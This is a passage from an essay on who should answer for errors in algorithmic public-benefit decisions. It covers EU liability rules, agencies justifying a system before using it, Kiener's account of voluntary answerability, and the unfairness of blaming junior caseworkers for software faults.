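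In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law, for claims based on fault under national law, that might have helped with other kinds of harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act may prevent some mistakes, but that does not settle who pays for the others. Several companies may also have helped build and supply the same system, a difficulty that Brando Benifei, a member who wants new liability rules, discussed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

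Vendors' secrecy makes all such claims harder, because a claimant can't point to a defect in software she has never seen. Under Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

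An agency can avoid much of this difficulty when it buys the software. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems and have outsiders audit them. A contract could also make the vendor reimburse the agency for any compensation it pays. The woman would then claim her €300 from the agency, which has lawyers and a copy of the software, and the agency would decide whether to seek reimbursement from the vendor.

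### Justifying the system before using it

Green wants agency leaders to explain themselves before anyone is harmed. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must publish a written justification and get it approved. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

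| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Humans decide, with software only where research shows it helps | Humans decide without it |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software decides mostly or entirely alone | Humans decide, with software only where research shows it helps |

An algorithm is trustworthy in this sense if rigorous tests show it is accurate and fair enough for the decision, and if outsiders can see how it works. The woman's agency could not have shown this for a program that confuses people with the same name. If the vendor repaired the program and new tests went well, Green's table would support letting it decide mostly alone, since checking whether someone has a job takes little discretion. The caseworker might then have no decision to sign.

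If the agency wants humans to check the software, it must also show that they can. Green proposes experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the work. These experiments could also use invented files with known errors. If caseworkers with 72 seconds per file missed most of the errors, the agency could not claim that their signatures protect anyone.

Green suggests adapting existing procedures for approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They publish a report on how they plan to use it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. A national agency could instead publish its plan, invite comments and explain how it responded to them. Canada's directive only partly meets this proposal, because publishing an assessment doesn't give the public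 a chance to stop the system.

Leaders who skipped these steps would find it harder to blame the caseworker later. Green would still hold staff partly accountable, but less so if the agency should not have been using the algorithm or if people could not reasonably have overseen it.

Approval could also give leaders a new excuse, since they could answer complaints by saying the council had agreed. Cabinet's approval of Robodebt provided little protection because the proposal was misleading. An approving body therefore needs the test results themselves and someone who can interpret them. Public justification does nothing for people harmed by an approved system, so agencies would still need a way to compensate them.

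### One payment, several explanations

If several people share these tasks, each may say that the mistake was someone else's. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that responsibility is "not a pie". When someone uses a system carelessly and its maker also built it badly, each owes a full explanation, even though the other owes one too. The paper is about AI agents that carry out long tasks for a person, but the argument is more general.

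The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, says that the real problem is an abundance of responsible people. If a driverless lorry kills someone, its engineers, testers, interface designers and user may all have contributed and had a duty to prevent such accidents. In the benefits case, the woman could receive separate letters from the vendor, the agency's computing department and the caseworker, none of which explains the whole mistake. It would help her more if the system's owner had to collect these explanations and give her a single account.

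With compensation, whatever one party pays reduces what the other owes, because someone needs to pay the €300 only once. She should not have to wait for the agency and the vendor to agree on their shares, so the simplest solution is to let her claim all of it from the agency and leave the two of them to divide the bill.

Another complaint is that money from an agency doesn't satisfy people who want to see a person held to account, but an agency can both compensate and discipline. If the owner ignored warnings about the fault, the agency can pay the woman and dismiss the owner. If everyone took proper care, punishment would be unjust and the retribution gap remains, but the owner could still meet her, explain the mistake and apologise. This may matter more than it sounds, since Americans who judged bail decisions in an earlier study by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha wanted a justification more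 than they wanted blame or compensation.

### Can a person agree to take the blame?

No minister or system owner can control every result, so an agency might offer to pay someone to accept responsibility for whatever the software does. The argument for allowing this is that the person agrees to it, earns more for it and follows a respectable tradition of people in charge answering for events they did not control. US Navy regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship as "absolute". The navy removed the captain of the destroyer Fitzgerald in 2017 after it collided with a container ship, although he was in his cabin at the time. In 1982, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry later decided that the government was not to blame for the invasion.

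In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens similarly argued that a senior officer could accept blame and punishment in advance for everything autonomous weapons did, as a condition of holding the post.

Kiener thinks an officer can't take on responsibility by promising to accept blame. Blaming someone morally means finding fault with them. The promise doesn't create a fault if the officer did nothing wrong, and it's unnecessary if they did. The law can punish people without proof of fault, but it mostly does so for minor offences that carry little stigma. Consent might make harsher punishment fairer if officers could decide separately about each risk. But they might then refuse, and nobody would have accepted responsibility.

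What a person can take on at will, in Kiener's view, is the obligation to answer. He compares it to making a promise:

1. People often benefit from having a claim on someone else, and from being able to insist on it or waive it.
2. Promises exist partly because they let us give one another such claims.
3. Someone harmed by an AI system has a similar interest in being owed an explanation, and sometimes nobody owes one yet.
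4. A person involved with the system can therefore create that obligation by accepting it, even after the harm.

The third step matters because an explanation someone owes is different from one they give as a favour. The woman could insist on an owed explanation and reject a poor one. For Kiener, only people who helped to develop or use the system can take responsibility in this sense, so a press officer who had nothing to do with the software could only pass on an explanation.

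Volunteers may not come forward, so Kiener would allow employers to make answerability a condition of some posts. In later work he argues that many people are answerable without volunteering, because it is enough to have caused a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation of what happened and what care he took. This differs from strict liability because evidence of proper care can protect him from blame, but he must still answer for the death.

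By this standard, the caseworker may owe the woman an answer too. Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that the conduct was not wrong, from an excuse, which admits that something went wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. "I had 72 seconds and couldn't see the employment record" is a good excuse. It is also useful because it points to whoever set the workload.

### Senior volunteers and junior staff

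Consent can justify some burdens better than others. An adult can agree to answer questions in public and to give up a powerful post if the department fails badly. Lord Carrington had no right to remain foreign secretary, and leaving office did not mark him as a criminal. Prison and disgrace are harder to justify this way because they mark a person as a wrongdoer. The objection from desert applies even to a well-paid volunteer, because accepting a salary does not make someone guilty.

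Juniors have a further complaint, because they have much less power to bargain. Suppose a caseworker has a 2 percent chance each year of losing the job over a mistake nobody could have caught, and that losing it would cost the caseworker €50,000. Fair pay for the risk would be at least

0.02 × €50,000 = €1,000 a year.

If the real risk is 10 percent, the figure is €5,000. The agency may know the program's error rate while the applicant doesn't, and an applicant who needs work may sign without asking. Even an accurate price would not protect someone who has no savings in the year they are dismissed.

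Paying a dozen caseworkers €1,000 each would cost the agency €12,000 a year, far less than the €200,000 it needs to fix the software. If the public accepts their dismissal as a solution, managers can put off the repair. The caseworkers' consent doesn't justify the harm this would do to claimants, who agreed to nothing.

Blaming the wrong person also makes the real fault harder to find. If investigators blame the caseworker's carelessness, nobody has a reason to examine the name matching, so the next woman with a common name loses her benefit as well. Other caseworkers learn to hide mistakes that could have revealed the fault. Schmitz and Bryson value accountability partly because it lets organisations improve, which an agency can't do if it has misidentified the cause.

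Junior officials can also appeal to the bargain that Schmitz and Bryson describe, in which officials take little blame in return for having little discretion. An agency breaks that bargain if it requires a caseworker to follow the software and then holds the caseworker responsible for the software's errors.

A senior owner who accepts the role knowingly is in a much better position than the caseworker, because the owner can ask for the error rate before accepting, demand more staff, and switch the program off. A ship's captain is in a similar position. He may be asleep during a collision, but he has trained the crew and decided when they must wake him. The owner must also investigate a mistake to explain it, so the agency learns something. An owner who lacks these powers is closer to the caseworker, whatever the salary. Canada's 2023 directive lets the head of a department name "any other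 person" in place of the assistant deputy minister. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* proposed changing this to "any other senior official". This would stop a department from giving the role to a junior employee, but it would not guarantee that the senior official could stop the program.
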